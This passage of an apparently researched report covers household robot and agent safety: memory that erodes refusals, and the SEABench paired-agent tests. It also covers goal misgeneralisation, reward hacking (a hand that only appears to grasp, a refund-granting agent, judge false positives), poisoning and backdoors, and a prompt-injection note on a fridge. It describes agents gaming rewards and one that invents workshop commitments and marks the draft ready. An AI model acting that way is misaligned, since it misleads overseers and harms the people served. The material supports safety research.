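In the memory test, a coding agent collected strategies during three rounds of ordinary software work. Afterwards it refused far fewer harmful requests, and the share of all harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. It neither refused nor completed another quarter of them. The fall in refusals therefore overstates how much harm the agent could do, at least for now.

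The new workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and combined them. In one example, it selected working malicious code over a simulation because the working code was more detailed. A household robot that compared several plans and picked the most complete one might have the same fault.

Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when they became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. This was reward hacking, in which an agent earns a reward without doing what people wanted. By contrast, safety declined gradually when repeated training changed a model's weights.

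One simulated agent does not show how common such collapses are, but the mechanism is plausible because a single new memory can affect every later task for which the software retrieves it. *TAME* (2026) describes how this can happen even when all tasks are harmless. An unsafe shortcut may earn a high score on a task where it does no damage, which makes the software more likely to retrieve it for other tasks. If the kitchen robot once kept moving while the toddler stood nearby, and the father praised it for finishing quickly, the robot could store the wrong reason for the praise.

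Shao and colleagues also told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, which recovered just over a quarter of the loss.

### Paired agents in SEABench

Comparing an agent before and after it builds up a memory does not show whether a particular failure would have happened anyway. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran each test on two agents with the same model. One could change its standing instructions, its memory or its tools and skills, and the other could not. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar and health records. The models tested were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

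The benchmark has 48 task sequences. Each begins with ordinary tasks in which the agent may store something useful, followed by tasks in which applying what it stored could be unsafe. In one sequence, an agent saved a rule to present reconstructed information confidently and leave out notes about missing evidence. A later task was to list the decisions from a workshop. The agent found no minutes, inferred five commitments and marked the draft ready for use.

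In the final tests, the self-changing agents failed on safety in 316 of 720 cases and the fixed agents in none. Das and colleagues had searched for tasks that the fixed agent handled safely and the self-changing one did not, which partly explains the contrast. The result therefore proves that such failures exist but doesn't measure how often they occur.

A fairer comparison covers all the candidate tasks tried during the search. On these, the self-changing agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the fixed agents in 833 (24 per cent). This gap is far too large to be chance, but these tasks also came from a search for failures, so both rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

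Self-changing agents also completed more of the final tasks, 47.2 per cent compared with 35.7 per cent. Changes to memory led to safety failures in 37.1 per cent of the final tests, about the same as changes to standing instructions (38.8 per cent) and less than changes to tools and skills (55.8 per cent). Memory failures often occurred because the agent had kept a rule but lost track of when it applied.

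### From written plans to moving robots

The household experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the closest evidence for home robots, but it tested written plans in a simulated home. A physical robot might fail to light the candle, or a limit in its controller might stop it. A robot can also do harm while following an acceptable plan, for instance by swinging its arm into a child, and tests of written plans would miss that.

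GPT-4o judged the plans and was also one of the models tested. Zhao and colleagues report that its judgements agree well with people's. A consistent bias in its judgements would affect the success rates both before and after memory was added, so the increases are more reliable than the exact percentages. The bias could still distort the increases if GPT-4o was more likely to count plans written with memory as successes because they were more orderly.

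The models date from 2024 and 2025, while HomeBody already uses a newer one. SEABench shows that self-changing agents using 2026 models can still become less safe, but its tasks involve emails and files. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that removing the memory made agents much safer, and that the risk persisted with a more realistic memory system. Its memories were built to represent a store that had already gone wrong, so the results do not show how often an ordinary store would reach that state.

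No one seems to have replicated the household result on a physical robot yet, so the idea that memory could make home robots less safe is a reasonable concern but has not been observed. Researchers could build a test from existing parts. They could let a robot like the one used by Qu and colleagues collect lessons from harmless chores, then give it hazardous instructions with safe props, once with its memory and once without.

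### Reading and deleting memories

People can read a memory and delete a single entry, such as the note about glasses, which they cannot do with weights. An engineer can also run the same instruction with and without the memory to see whether the memory changes the plan.

Reading the memory entries is less useful for predicting how they will affect the robot's behaviour. A parent reading "break tasks into smaller, actionable steps" would have no reason to remove it, but it was one of the lessons behind the plan with the lit candle. Testing the robot with all its entries in place, on hazardous instructions as well as ordinary chores, would reveal more than checking each entry for harmful content.

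Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and flags risks the agent has not resolved. In tests with Kimi K2.5, it caught 88.9 per cent of the harmful outputs that followed changes to memory, but only 54.8 per cent of those that followed changes to tools and skills. Bad memories show up in the reasoning more often than faulty tools, which can do harm even when the reasoning looks harmless.

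Deleting memories also becomes harder as they build on one another. Once PhysMem adopts a rule, it removes the supporting records to save space. The family could then read the rule but not the episodes it came from, and deleting one evening's recording would leave the rule in place. Software that kept track of each lesson's sources could find and remove the lessons that depend on a deleted record. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory is simpler, but it also erases the useful lessons added since.

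## How robots learn wrong goals from rewards and from people

Nobody can look up a robot's goal in its network's weights, whereas a family can read and delete a bad note in the robot's memory. A robot with the wrong goal may pass every test in familiar situations, because the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same actions there. A robot can learn the wrong goal even if every reward in training was correct. Faulty rewards and careless or hostile teachers can also train a robot towards the wrong goal.

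### Lost skill and wrong goal

Suppose engineers also train the kitchen robot to load the dishwasher, rewarding it for each dirty dish it puts inside. In the laboratory, dirty dishes always stand beside the sink, but in the family's kitchen, that is where clean baby bottles are left to dry. A robot that loses its skill in the new kitchen might knock the bottles over, while one that keeps its skill but has learned to load whatever is beside the sink will stack them neatly in the dishwasher with the dirty plates.

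In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong goal. They argue that this might be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

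Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin, and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

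They also give a formal definition. Let τ be a record of what the agent did in the new conditions, p_agt(τ) the probability of that record if the agent was pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) its probability under an arbitrary policy with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward in the new conditions and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Varied training prevents this only if it varies the right feature. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, used 100,000 different levels, but the coin was on the right in all of them. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

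An agent can learn a wrong goal even if that goal does not match the right one perfectly in training. In another game by Langosco and colleagues, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training and plentiful in the test, where the agent collected every key before opening the remaining chests. It had learned to value the keys themselves as well as the chests. In CoinRun, the network that chose actions and the network that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. This matters for methods like RECAP, which use a separate value model to determine which of the robot's actions count as good.

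### Robot policies that pursue the wrong object

All these agents were in games, but recent studies of robot policies describe both kinds of failure, usually under other names. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested VLAs on 50 simulated tasks and found that in unfamiliar conditions the policies often had coherent intentions but faltered in carrying them out, which is a loss of skill. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 reached accurately for the wrong one of two swapped objects, which looked more like a wrong goal.

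*APT* (2026) suggests why a VLA may ignore what it was told to fetch. Each frame of a demonstration has a new image and a new motor command, but the whole demonstration has only one instruction. For the kitchen robot, that means 300 pairs of images and motor commands but only one sentence. A network that starts untrained can learn to predict the motor commands from the images alone, which is an example of shortcut learning.

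These policies learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, so the definition by Langosco and colleagues does not strictly apply to them. It is also unclear how much skill a robot needs before its error counts as pursuing the wrong goal rather than lacking ability. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these two failures overlap in agents that plan, because judging whether a target is worth pursuing includes judging whether the agent can reach it.

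### The hand that only appeared to grasp

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. Reward hacking happens when the reward itself is wrong and the agent learns the behaviour it rewards. An early case of reward hacking came from an attempt to let people teach robots without writing a reward function.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned a reward r̂ that best explained the answers. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips, then the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

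P(1 preferred to 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the predicted reward, r̂, is 2 higher for one attempt than for another, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 88 per cent. The policy trained on r̂ while people kept comparing its latest attempts. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people comparing video clips of its behaviour saw only that one viewpoint, so they had no reason to prefer a real grasp. A reward function fitted to their answers would score real and apparent grasps about equally, and hovering in front of an object is easier than picking it up.

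Christiano and colleagues found that collecting people's answers throughout training stops a policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This works when the person can see the mistake. With the robot hand, more answers from the same viewpoint would only have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

### When a network judges success

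People judged each attempt in the RECAP experiments. Human judging becomes expensive when a fleet makes thousands of attempts a day, so developers increasingly use a vision-language model instead. The model scores each attempt from the camera images and the instruction, and that score becomes the reward.

These judges make mistakes that a person would notice. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics, on recordings of physical robots. One recording ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of lying on it, but the model gave the robot 5 out of 5. Undeserved high scores like this can reinforce the wrong behaviour. In another recording, the robot pulled a drawer open as asked, but the model scored it 2, and errors of this kind weaken the training signal.

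A policy in training also tends to find such errors. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly because the policies discovered behaviour that raised the predicted progress without solving the task. Typical errors were missing a brief event or giving credit because the gripper was close to the object. When the paper's own specialised judge failed, it was more often because its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the judge's reward rose throughout training although the agent never succeeded.

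A developer who checks some attempts by hand would soon notice a policy that never succeeds. False positives, which are failures that the judge accepts, are harder to notice when real success is rising too. Suppose the family asks for the toddler's plastic cup, and the robot sometimes brings a drinking glass. The manufacturer uses a neural network to judge 1,000 attempts and trains the next policy to copy the ones the network accepts. The numbers in this example are invented.

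| Result (invented figures) | Attempts | Accepted by the judge | Share of new training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the plastic cup | 300 | 270 (90%) | 71% |
| Brings a glass | 100 | 80 (80%) | 21% |
| Brings nothing | 600 | 30 (5%) | 8% |

The judge is right about 270 + 20 + 570 = 860 attempts, or 86 per cent, which sounds respectable. If the new policy reproduces the training data exactly, its success rate rises from 30 to 71 per cent. But it now brings the toddler a glass in 21 per cent of attempts instead of 10. For a result *c* with old share p(c) and acceptance rate a(c), the new share is

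p′(c) = p(c) · a(c) / ā

where ā is the average acceptance rate, here 38 per cent. Anything the judge accepts more often than that becomes more common, whether it is right or wrong. A second round raises success to 79 per cent and leaves the glasses at about 21. By then nearly all the failures that the judge could recognise have gone, and the remaining ones are those it mistakes for success.

### The wrong drawer

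In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed this effect on a robot. They trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of several. The judge was Robometer, a network that estimates the probability of success from eight camera frames. For comparison, they trained other copies of the policy with the simulator's record of which drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a physical robot arm, with 120 attempts per row.

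| Share of attempts (%) | Simulation, right drawer | Simulation, wrong drawer | Physical arm, right drawer | Physical arm, wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Reward from Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Reward from the simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer with other drawers put back | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

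With Robometer as the judge, the robot succeeded more often but also opened the wrong drawer more often. The physical arm opened the wrong drawer in 29 attempts, up from 10. A second judge, the RoboReward-8B model, had the same effect in simulation.

Robometer had looked reliable beforehand. When given a randomly chosen success and failure, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But in most failures the robot hardly moved anything, which made them easy to recognise. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. It detected that a drawer was opening, but not whether it was the one the instruction meant. Its average score was 0.64 for the right drawer and 0.61 for the wrong one, compared with 0.32 over all attempts.

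In this task, scores follow much the same rule as acceptance rates. Under gentle training, a result becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Luo and colleagues applied a related rule to a second simulated task, stacking a red cube next to a decoy, and predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and fell from 18 per cent to zero in the other two. Because the predictions were made before training, they are better evidence for the explanation than a fit to known results would be.

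The rule also led to a remedy. After each simulated attempt, software reset every drawer that the instruction had not named, rendered the images again and showed them to the same judge. Opening the wrong drawer then looked the same as doing nothing. The last row of the table shows the result. This method requires a simulator, because nobody can reset the drawers in a real kitchen this way before the judge sees the images.

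The physical test covered one task, and the policies learned entirely in simulation. The test shows that a habit reinforced by false positives carries over to a real arm, but it doesn't measure how quickly a robot would develop such a habit while working in a home.

### Rewards written by language models

A reward written as program code is easier to inspect than a judge model's standards, which are encoded in its weights. Eureka, a 2023 system from researchers at Nvidia and several universities, used GPT-4 to write such code. It trained simulated robots with several versions of a reward, then prompted GPT-4 with the results to get improved versions. A 2024 successor produced policies that also worked on physical robots.

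Suppose the family asks its robot to tidy up the toys quickly, and a language model turns this into

reward = 10 · (toys in basket) − 0.1 · (seconds) − 1 · (toys dropped)

Anyone who can read the line can see that it omits the cat asleep among the toys. The weights also make dropping a toy as bad as taking ten extra seconds, so the robot gains by dropping one whenever that saves more than ten seconds. The family asked for speed, but nobody in the house, and perhaps nobody at the manufacturer, ever said how many seconds a dropped toy was worth.

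Reading a reward's code does not reveal everything the robot will do with it. Luo and colleagues tried the seemingly obvious rule of cancelling the reward whenever a drawer other than the requested one moved, but it failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too. OpenAI published a reward for the backflip that its researchers had spent two hours writing. Among other things, it multiplies backward rotation by a factor that grows with height, and it has no term for the landing. The robot trained on it learned to flip, but much less elegantly than the one that learned from human comparisons.

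A language model can also write the curriculum, the series of practice tasks that leads up to the final one. A curriculum is harder to audit than reward code because an auditor has to notice what all the tasks have in common. If every practice room has only toys on the floor, "put the toys in the basket" and "put whatever is on the floor in the basket" earn the same reward. Even with faultless reward code, the robot could then put the father's slippers in with the toys, for the same reason that the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

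### Parents who disagree and operators with bad habits

When a robot learns in a home, everyone who corrects it is teaching it, and some of their corrections will be accidental. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people comparing two clips of behaviour answer at random 10 per cent of the time, even when one clip is obviously better. These random errors mostly cancel out as answers accumulate, but a consistent bias does not. *B-Pref* (2021) notes that a method that ignores a teacher's biases may infer the wrong preferences.

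Two consistent teachers can also look like one undecided teacher. Suppose the father always prefers glasses on the counter, the mother always prefers them in the cupboard, and the father gives 60 per cent of the corrections. Fitting the formula for preferences to these corrections gives the counter a reward ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 higher than the cupboard, as if one person mildly preferred the counter. A policy that maximises this reward will put every glass on the counter. To do better, the software would need to know who gave each correction, or ask the family to decide where the glasses go.

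Demonstrations record people's habits as well as their skills. An operator may keep the arm moving near a toddler because they have seen that the child is about to step back, but the recording doesn't include that reason. Behaviour cloning counts any departure from the recorded command as an error, so training would penalise a policy for stopping. Videos of people doing housework, such as those Figure used for pretraining, may show them standing on chairs and carrying knives carelessly. The risk that robots will copy such habits is an inference from how the training works, and no one has measured this failure on a household robot.

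### Teaching a machine badly on purpose

The usual precedent for hostile teaching is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from its conversations and released on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist messages. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack.

It is unclear how much Tay learned from its attackers. In many of its worst posts, it was repeating text after a user told it to "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Microsoft has not made clear whether that function was built in. Tay also gave some offensive answers without such a command, but these could have come from its original training data. The episode is good evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a public machine, but only weak evidence that a few hours of bad teaching can change what a machine has learned.

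Household robots have fewer teachers. When a manufacturer pools recordings from many homes, one bad teacher has little influence, except in situations that are rare in the recordings. Suppose the recordings come from 1,000 homes, only four of which have a stairgate, and a teenager in one of those four keeps teaching the robot to leave the gate open. That home supplies about 0.1 per cent of all recordings but a quarter of those that show a gate.

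### Poisoned data and misleading signs

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to change how the finished network behaves. One variant, called a backdoor, leaves the network behaving normally until it meets a particular trigger. Ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that developers often train VLAs on demonstrations from many sources, and that nobody may have vetted them. One widely used collection combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. Memories of harmless chores became dangerous by accident, but an attacker could also make a robot's memory dangerous deliberately by targeting its stored experience.

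An attacker who cannot reach the training data may still be able to change what the robot sees. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes how small changes to a camera's input may cause an autonomous car to misread a stop sign. Several of the attacks it lists used altered physical objects, but they usually targeted a network that recognises or tracks things in images, not a complete vehicle or robot. An attack on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid research robot, altered the image data directly. These attacks show that deliberately altered inputs can make perception fail. Whether the machine then acts dangerously depends on its other sensors, its controller and its speed.

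Robots built on language models have a similar problem with written words in their surroundings, because they can have trouble telling an instruction from text they happen to read. A visitor might stick a note on the family's fridge telling the robot to leave the back door open. If the robot's policy is fixed, the note's effect should end when someone takes it down. Removing the note will not be enough if the software has stored the message as a household rule, or if the manufacturer has trained on that evening's recording.

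## Predicting failures and changes in behaviour

With timely warning, people could limit the harm from some of these faults. A warning might be about unfamiliar input, a rollout that may be about to fail, or how the robot will behave after it has learned more. The last is the hardest to predict because it depends partly on experience the robot has yet to gather.

### Unfamiliar inputs and failed rollouts

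Unfamiliarity and failure are loosely connected. A new tea towel on the oven door makes the camera image unfamiliar, but the kitchen robot may still put a glass away. To measure the connection, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, ran OpenVLA through 1,400 simulated rollouts, each with one of the seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus, and 751 succeeded. The failure rate ranged from 27.5 per cent with a new object layout to 77.5 per cent with a new camera position.

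Before each rollout, a classifier used the first image and the instruction to estimate whether the input was unfamiliar. It flagged 1,184 of the 1,400 rollouts. Of the flagged rollouts, 604 failed (51 per cent), compared with 45 of the 216 that it missed (21 per cent). A robot that did not start when the classifier flagged its input would have avoided 604 failures, but it would also have lost 580 successes and still failed 45 times.

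Robots can also fail on familiar input. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran a version of OpenVLA on five of LIBERO's longer tasks with unchanged images, and it failed in 43 of 100 rollouts. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not have predicted those failures.

### Novelty scores

A novelty score measures how far the current input is from familiar ones. The comparison usually uses the policy's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and command. One method clusters the activations from successful familiar rollouts and uses the distance to the nearest cluster centre as the score.

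Another method, random network distillation, uses two extra networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on familiar activations. The second network's error is the score, and it tends to be larger on unfamiliar activations because the network was not trained on them.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether such uncertainty scores predict failure. They ran π0.5 in 6,000 simulated rollouts across 12 groups of altered LIBERO tasks. Their main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

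Random network distillation scored from 0.54 to 0.97 depending on the group of tasks, and clustering from 0.36 to 0.95. A score of 0.36 means that successful rollouts mostly looked more novel than failed ones. Novelty predicted failure much better on a physical arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box and was then given a black one. Over 50 rollouts, random network distillation scored 0.95, the highest of the five methods tested. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may track failure more closely with only one task in a fairly constrained scene.

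Their own method measures how firmly the training data determine the policy's response. It creates four altered copies of the policy by adding small random corrections to the weights, in the same compact form as LoRA. At each step, the robot carries out the original policy's commands, while the software compares them with the copies' commands and uses the variance as the score. The copies should disagree where the training data did not determine the response.

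This score had an average AUROC of 0.87 in simulation, compared with 0.74 for random network distillation and 0.63 for clustering. But it reached only 0.64 on the Object tasks with moved objects, possibly because a policy following a shortcut can be consistently wrong. If π0.5 always reaches for where an object used to be, slightly altered copies of it will probably do the same.

The method needs no training, but someone has to choose the size of the corrections. The best setting was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the physical arm. At 0.3, the arm's AUROC fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose the arm's setting using ten failed rollouts, so a company would still need to collect a few failures from its own robot.

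### Detectors that learn from failures

A failure detector can instead learn which activations tend to precede failure. SAFE, a 2025 design that several later detectors build on, trains a small network on rollouts labelled as successes or failures, without changing the policy. At each step, the network takes the policy's activations and outputs a risk score.

Such detectors can perform better in a test than they would in use. Mahato and Ren covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut success from 57 to 17 per cent. Within the failed rollouts, a simple detector distinguished steps just before the failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.97. When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead, the same detector reached only 0.69.

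The rollouts used for fitting and testing also shared tasks, starting positions and random seed, so Mahato and Ren claim only that the signal is visible in retrospect. They set the alarm threshold so that 95 per cent of the scores in unchanged conditions fell below it. Because each rollout has many steps, the alarm still went off an average of 3.3 times per rollout. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because the policy often failed in those conditions, but a family would soon ignore alarms that went off three times per chore.

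Waiting longer to make a prediction makes it more accurate but leaves less time to act on it. VLA-Scope's second stage combines the kind of change in the input, the size and jerkiness of the commands so far, and an average of the activations. When Zhu and colleagues tested it on tasks absent from its training data, in rollouts of up to 220 actions, its AUROC was 0.69 after 10 actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60. SAFE reached 0.81 after 60. Some failures also start late. In one rollout, the robot looked normal at step 60, then hardly moved for about a hundred steps and ran out of time.

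A detector trained on whole failed rollouts may partly learn to recognise the aftermath of a failure, such as a dropped glass. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a detector designed to avoid this. The researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark when the failure became apparent in each video, and trained the detector on each failed rollout only up to that moment.

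They then measured the share of failures detected by that moment, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. Alarms unrelated to the outcome would score roughly 20 per cent. On simulated tasks that required an unseen skill, VLA-TuG scored 39 per cent and the better version of SAFE scored 30 per cent. On unseen tasks with a physical robot, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 per cent and SAFE 25.1 per cent, so neither gave much more early warning than chance.

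### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

A detector produces a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from earlier rollouts and limits the rate of false alarms. Lee and Har use a simple version of this method.

Engineers collect *N* successful rollouts in familiar conditions, separate from any used to build the detector. For each one, they record the highest score at any step. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, sort the *N* values from lowest to highest, and take the value in position

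k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 50 and α = 0.05, k = ⌈48.45⌉ = 49, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 50 values.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the robot completes another successful rollout under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, a property called exchangeability. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, with probability 2/51, or 3.9 per cent. This holds however the scores are distributed. With fewer than 19 rollouts, *k* would be larger than *N*, and the method could not guarantee a 5 per cent rate.

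The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that produced random scores would satisfy it while missing nearly every failure. The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, so the threshold from one set of 50 may produce more false alarms than the guaranteed rate.

The guarantee no longer holds in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose low evening sun slightly raises every score in the family's kitchen. A new successful rollout will then rank in the top two more often than 2 times in 51, and the formula does not give the new rate. If the new conditions lower the scores instead, the robot may fail without an alarm. The calibration rollouts do not show which will happen.

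Podolinsky and colleagues tested this loss in 14 simulation runs that divided tasks into familiar and unseen in different ways. A conformal method much like the one above kept to its target false-alarm rate in 57 to 71 per cent of runs on familiar tasks, depending on the target, but in at most 21 per cent of runs on unseen tasks.

Their alternative calibrates the alarm to meet two targets, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of early detections. Under familiar conditions, both should hold with at least 90 per cent probability. If the data cannot support them, the method provides no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs for most targets. When it did provide one, the false-alarm target held in every run on familiar tasks and in 40 to 86 per cent of runs on unseen ones. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the new method could leave out the hardest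 runs while the conformal method always gave a threshold. Still, a company would probably rather know before release that it lacks the data for a reliable alarm.

### Calibrating on deliberate changes

Engineers can also make the calibration data more like the conditions the robot will meet. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) build on SAFE. They place distracting objects in the scene, reword the instruction or do both, then run the policy again and record whether it succeeds. They add these rollouts to both the detector's training data and its calibration data.

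The table gives F1 scores, which combine P, the share of alarms that are correct, and R, the share of failures detected, as 2PR/(P + R). Rajaprakash and colleagues averaged the scores over nine alarm thresholds. The physical tests used a robot arm running either π0 or its variant π0-FAST, with changes such as new objects, clutter and different lighting.

| F1 score | Simulation, π0 | Simulation, OpenVLA | Physical arm, π0 | Physical arm, π0-FAST |
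|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings, but on the physical arm with π0 it did worse than a program that predicts failure every time. That program scores well because about 58 per cent of those rollouts failed and F1 doesn't count successful rollouts that are correctly left alone. It would be useless in a home because it would interrupt every job. Still, SAFECAST's average F1 of 0.54 means that across these thresholds it missed many failures, raised many false alarms or both.

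Collecting failures on a physical robot is slow, so Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained a detector in simulation and used physical rollouts only to calibrate it. This worked better than both training and calibrating the detector on the small physical data set.

The added rollouts help when the engineers have guessed roughly what will change. As Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge, the rollouts do not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary new conditions. For example, rollouts with extra clutter and reworded requests would do little to prepare the kitchen robot's detector for worn fingertips.

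### How many alarms are correct

An alarm's reliability depends on how often the robot fails as well as on the detector. Suppose the kitchen robot does 1,000 jobs and fails at 10 per cent of them. Its detector catches 90 per cent of failures but also flags 8 per cent of successes. It therefore raises 90 correct alarms and 0.08 × 900 = 72 false ones, so about 56 per cent of its alarms are correct. In general, with failure rate π, detection rate TPR and false-alarm rate FPR,

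P(failure | alarm) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The same detector becomes less convincing as the robot improves:

| Jobs that fail | Correct alarms per 1,000 jobs | False alarms per 1,000 jobs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 40 | 92% |
| 10% | 90 | 72 | 56% |
| 2% | 18 | 78 | 19% |

Published results often come from tests in which about half the rollouts fail, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be on a commercial robot, which should fail less often. By step 60, VLA-Scope's score had crossed its threshold at least once in 83.5 per cent of the failures and 50.7 per cent of the successes. At those rates, if only 10 per cent of rollouts failed, about 15 per cent of the alarms would be correct. Counting only the rollouts whose score was past the threshold at step 60 would raise this to about 39 per cent, because many of the earlier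 alarms were temporary, but it would catch fewer failures.

Podolinsky and colleagues use the formula to calculate a minimum share of correct alarms, which was between 58 and 71 per cent in their tests. This minimum depends on the failure rate in those tests, so a company would have to recalculate it for its own robot, and again after any update that changed the robot's failure rate.

### Forecasts from edited images

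A manufacturer wants to find a robot's weaknesses before it reaches a family's kitchen. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, which forecasts a policy's success rate in new conditions without running the robot there.

RoboART starts with camera images from the beginning of familiar rollouts. An image generator edits them according to a written request, such as adding a person close to the table or changing the table's colour. It produces four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the most accurate or rejects them all. The software then measures the distance between the policy's activations for each edited image and those for the most similar familiar images, and flags the edited image if that distance exceeds a threshold.

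Majumdar and colleagues use novelty to predict success by setting the threshold so that the share of unedited images flagged equals the policy's known failure rate. If the kitchen robot succeeds 65 per cent of the time in the laboratory, the threshold flags 35 per cent of ordinary laboratory images. If it then flags 80 per cent of the images with a patterned counter, the predicted success rate with that counter is 20 per cent.

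They compared these forecasts with more than 500 physical trials of two policies under twelve changed conditions. Forecast and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. If the trials were spread evenly, each policy had about 20 per condition, and chance alone would shift the measured rates by roughly 5 to 9 points. Much of the 10-point error may therefore come from the small number of trials rather than the forecast.

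A robot's weaknesses can be hard to guess. One policy had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects and positions, but raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut its success rate from about 65 to 10 per cent. A person standing unusually close made hardly any difference. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height would reduce success more.

Unfamiliar input is a poor guide to whether a rollout will fail, but novelty works here because RoboART forecasts an average for each condition. It can be wrong about individual images as long as the errors cancel. RoboART still assumes that novelty and failure are linked, and the trials support that assumption for these two policies.

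Forecasts with an average error of 10 to 19 points are too imprecise to establish that a robot will succeed 95 per cent of the time, but they can still help identify where more data would be useful. Majumdar and colleagues collected new demonstrations in the three conditions with the lowest predicted success. After further training, the success rate in those conditions rose to two to seven times its earlier level, and in conditions where they had collected no new data it rose to two to five times its earlier level.

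RoboART can predict only the effects of changes visible in the first image. It would miss a stoneware bowl that looks like plastic, or a toddler who arrives halfway through the job.

### Rehearsals in a world model

A world model can simulate a policy's whole rollout. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) uses a video generator that takes recent camera frames and the robot's next commands and predicts the frames that follow. The policy uses those frames to choose its next commands, and the cycle continues for hundreds of steps without a physical robot. GPT-4o then judges from the generated frames whether the task succeeded.

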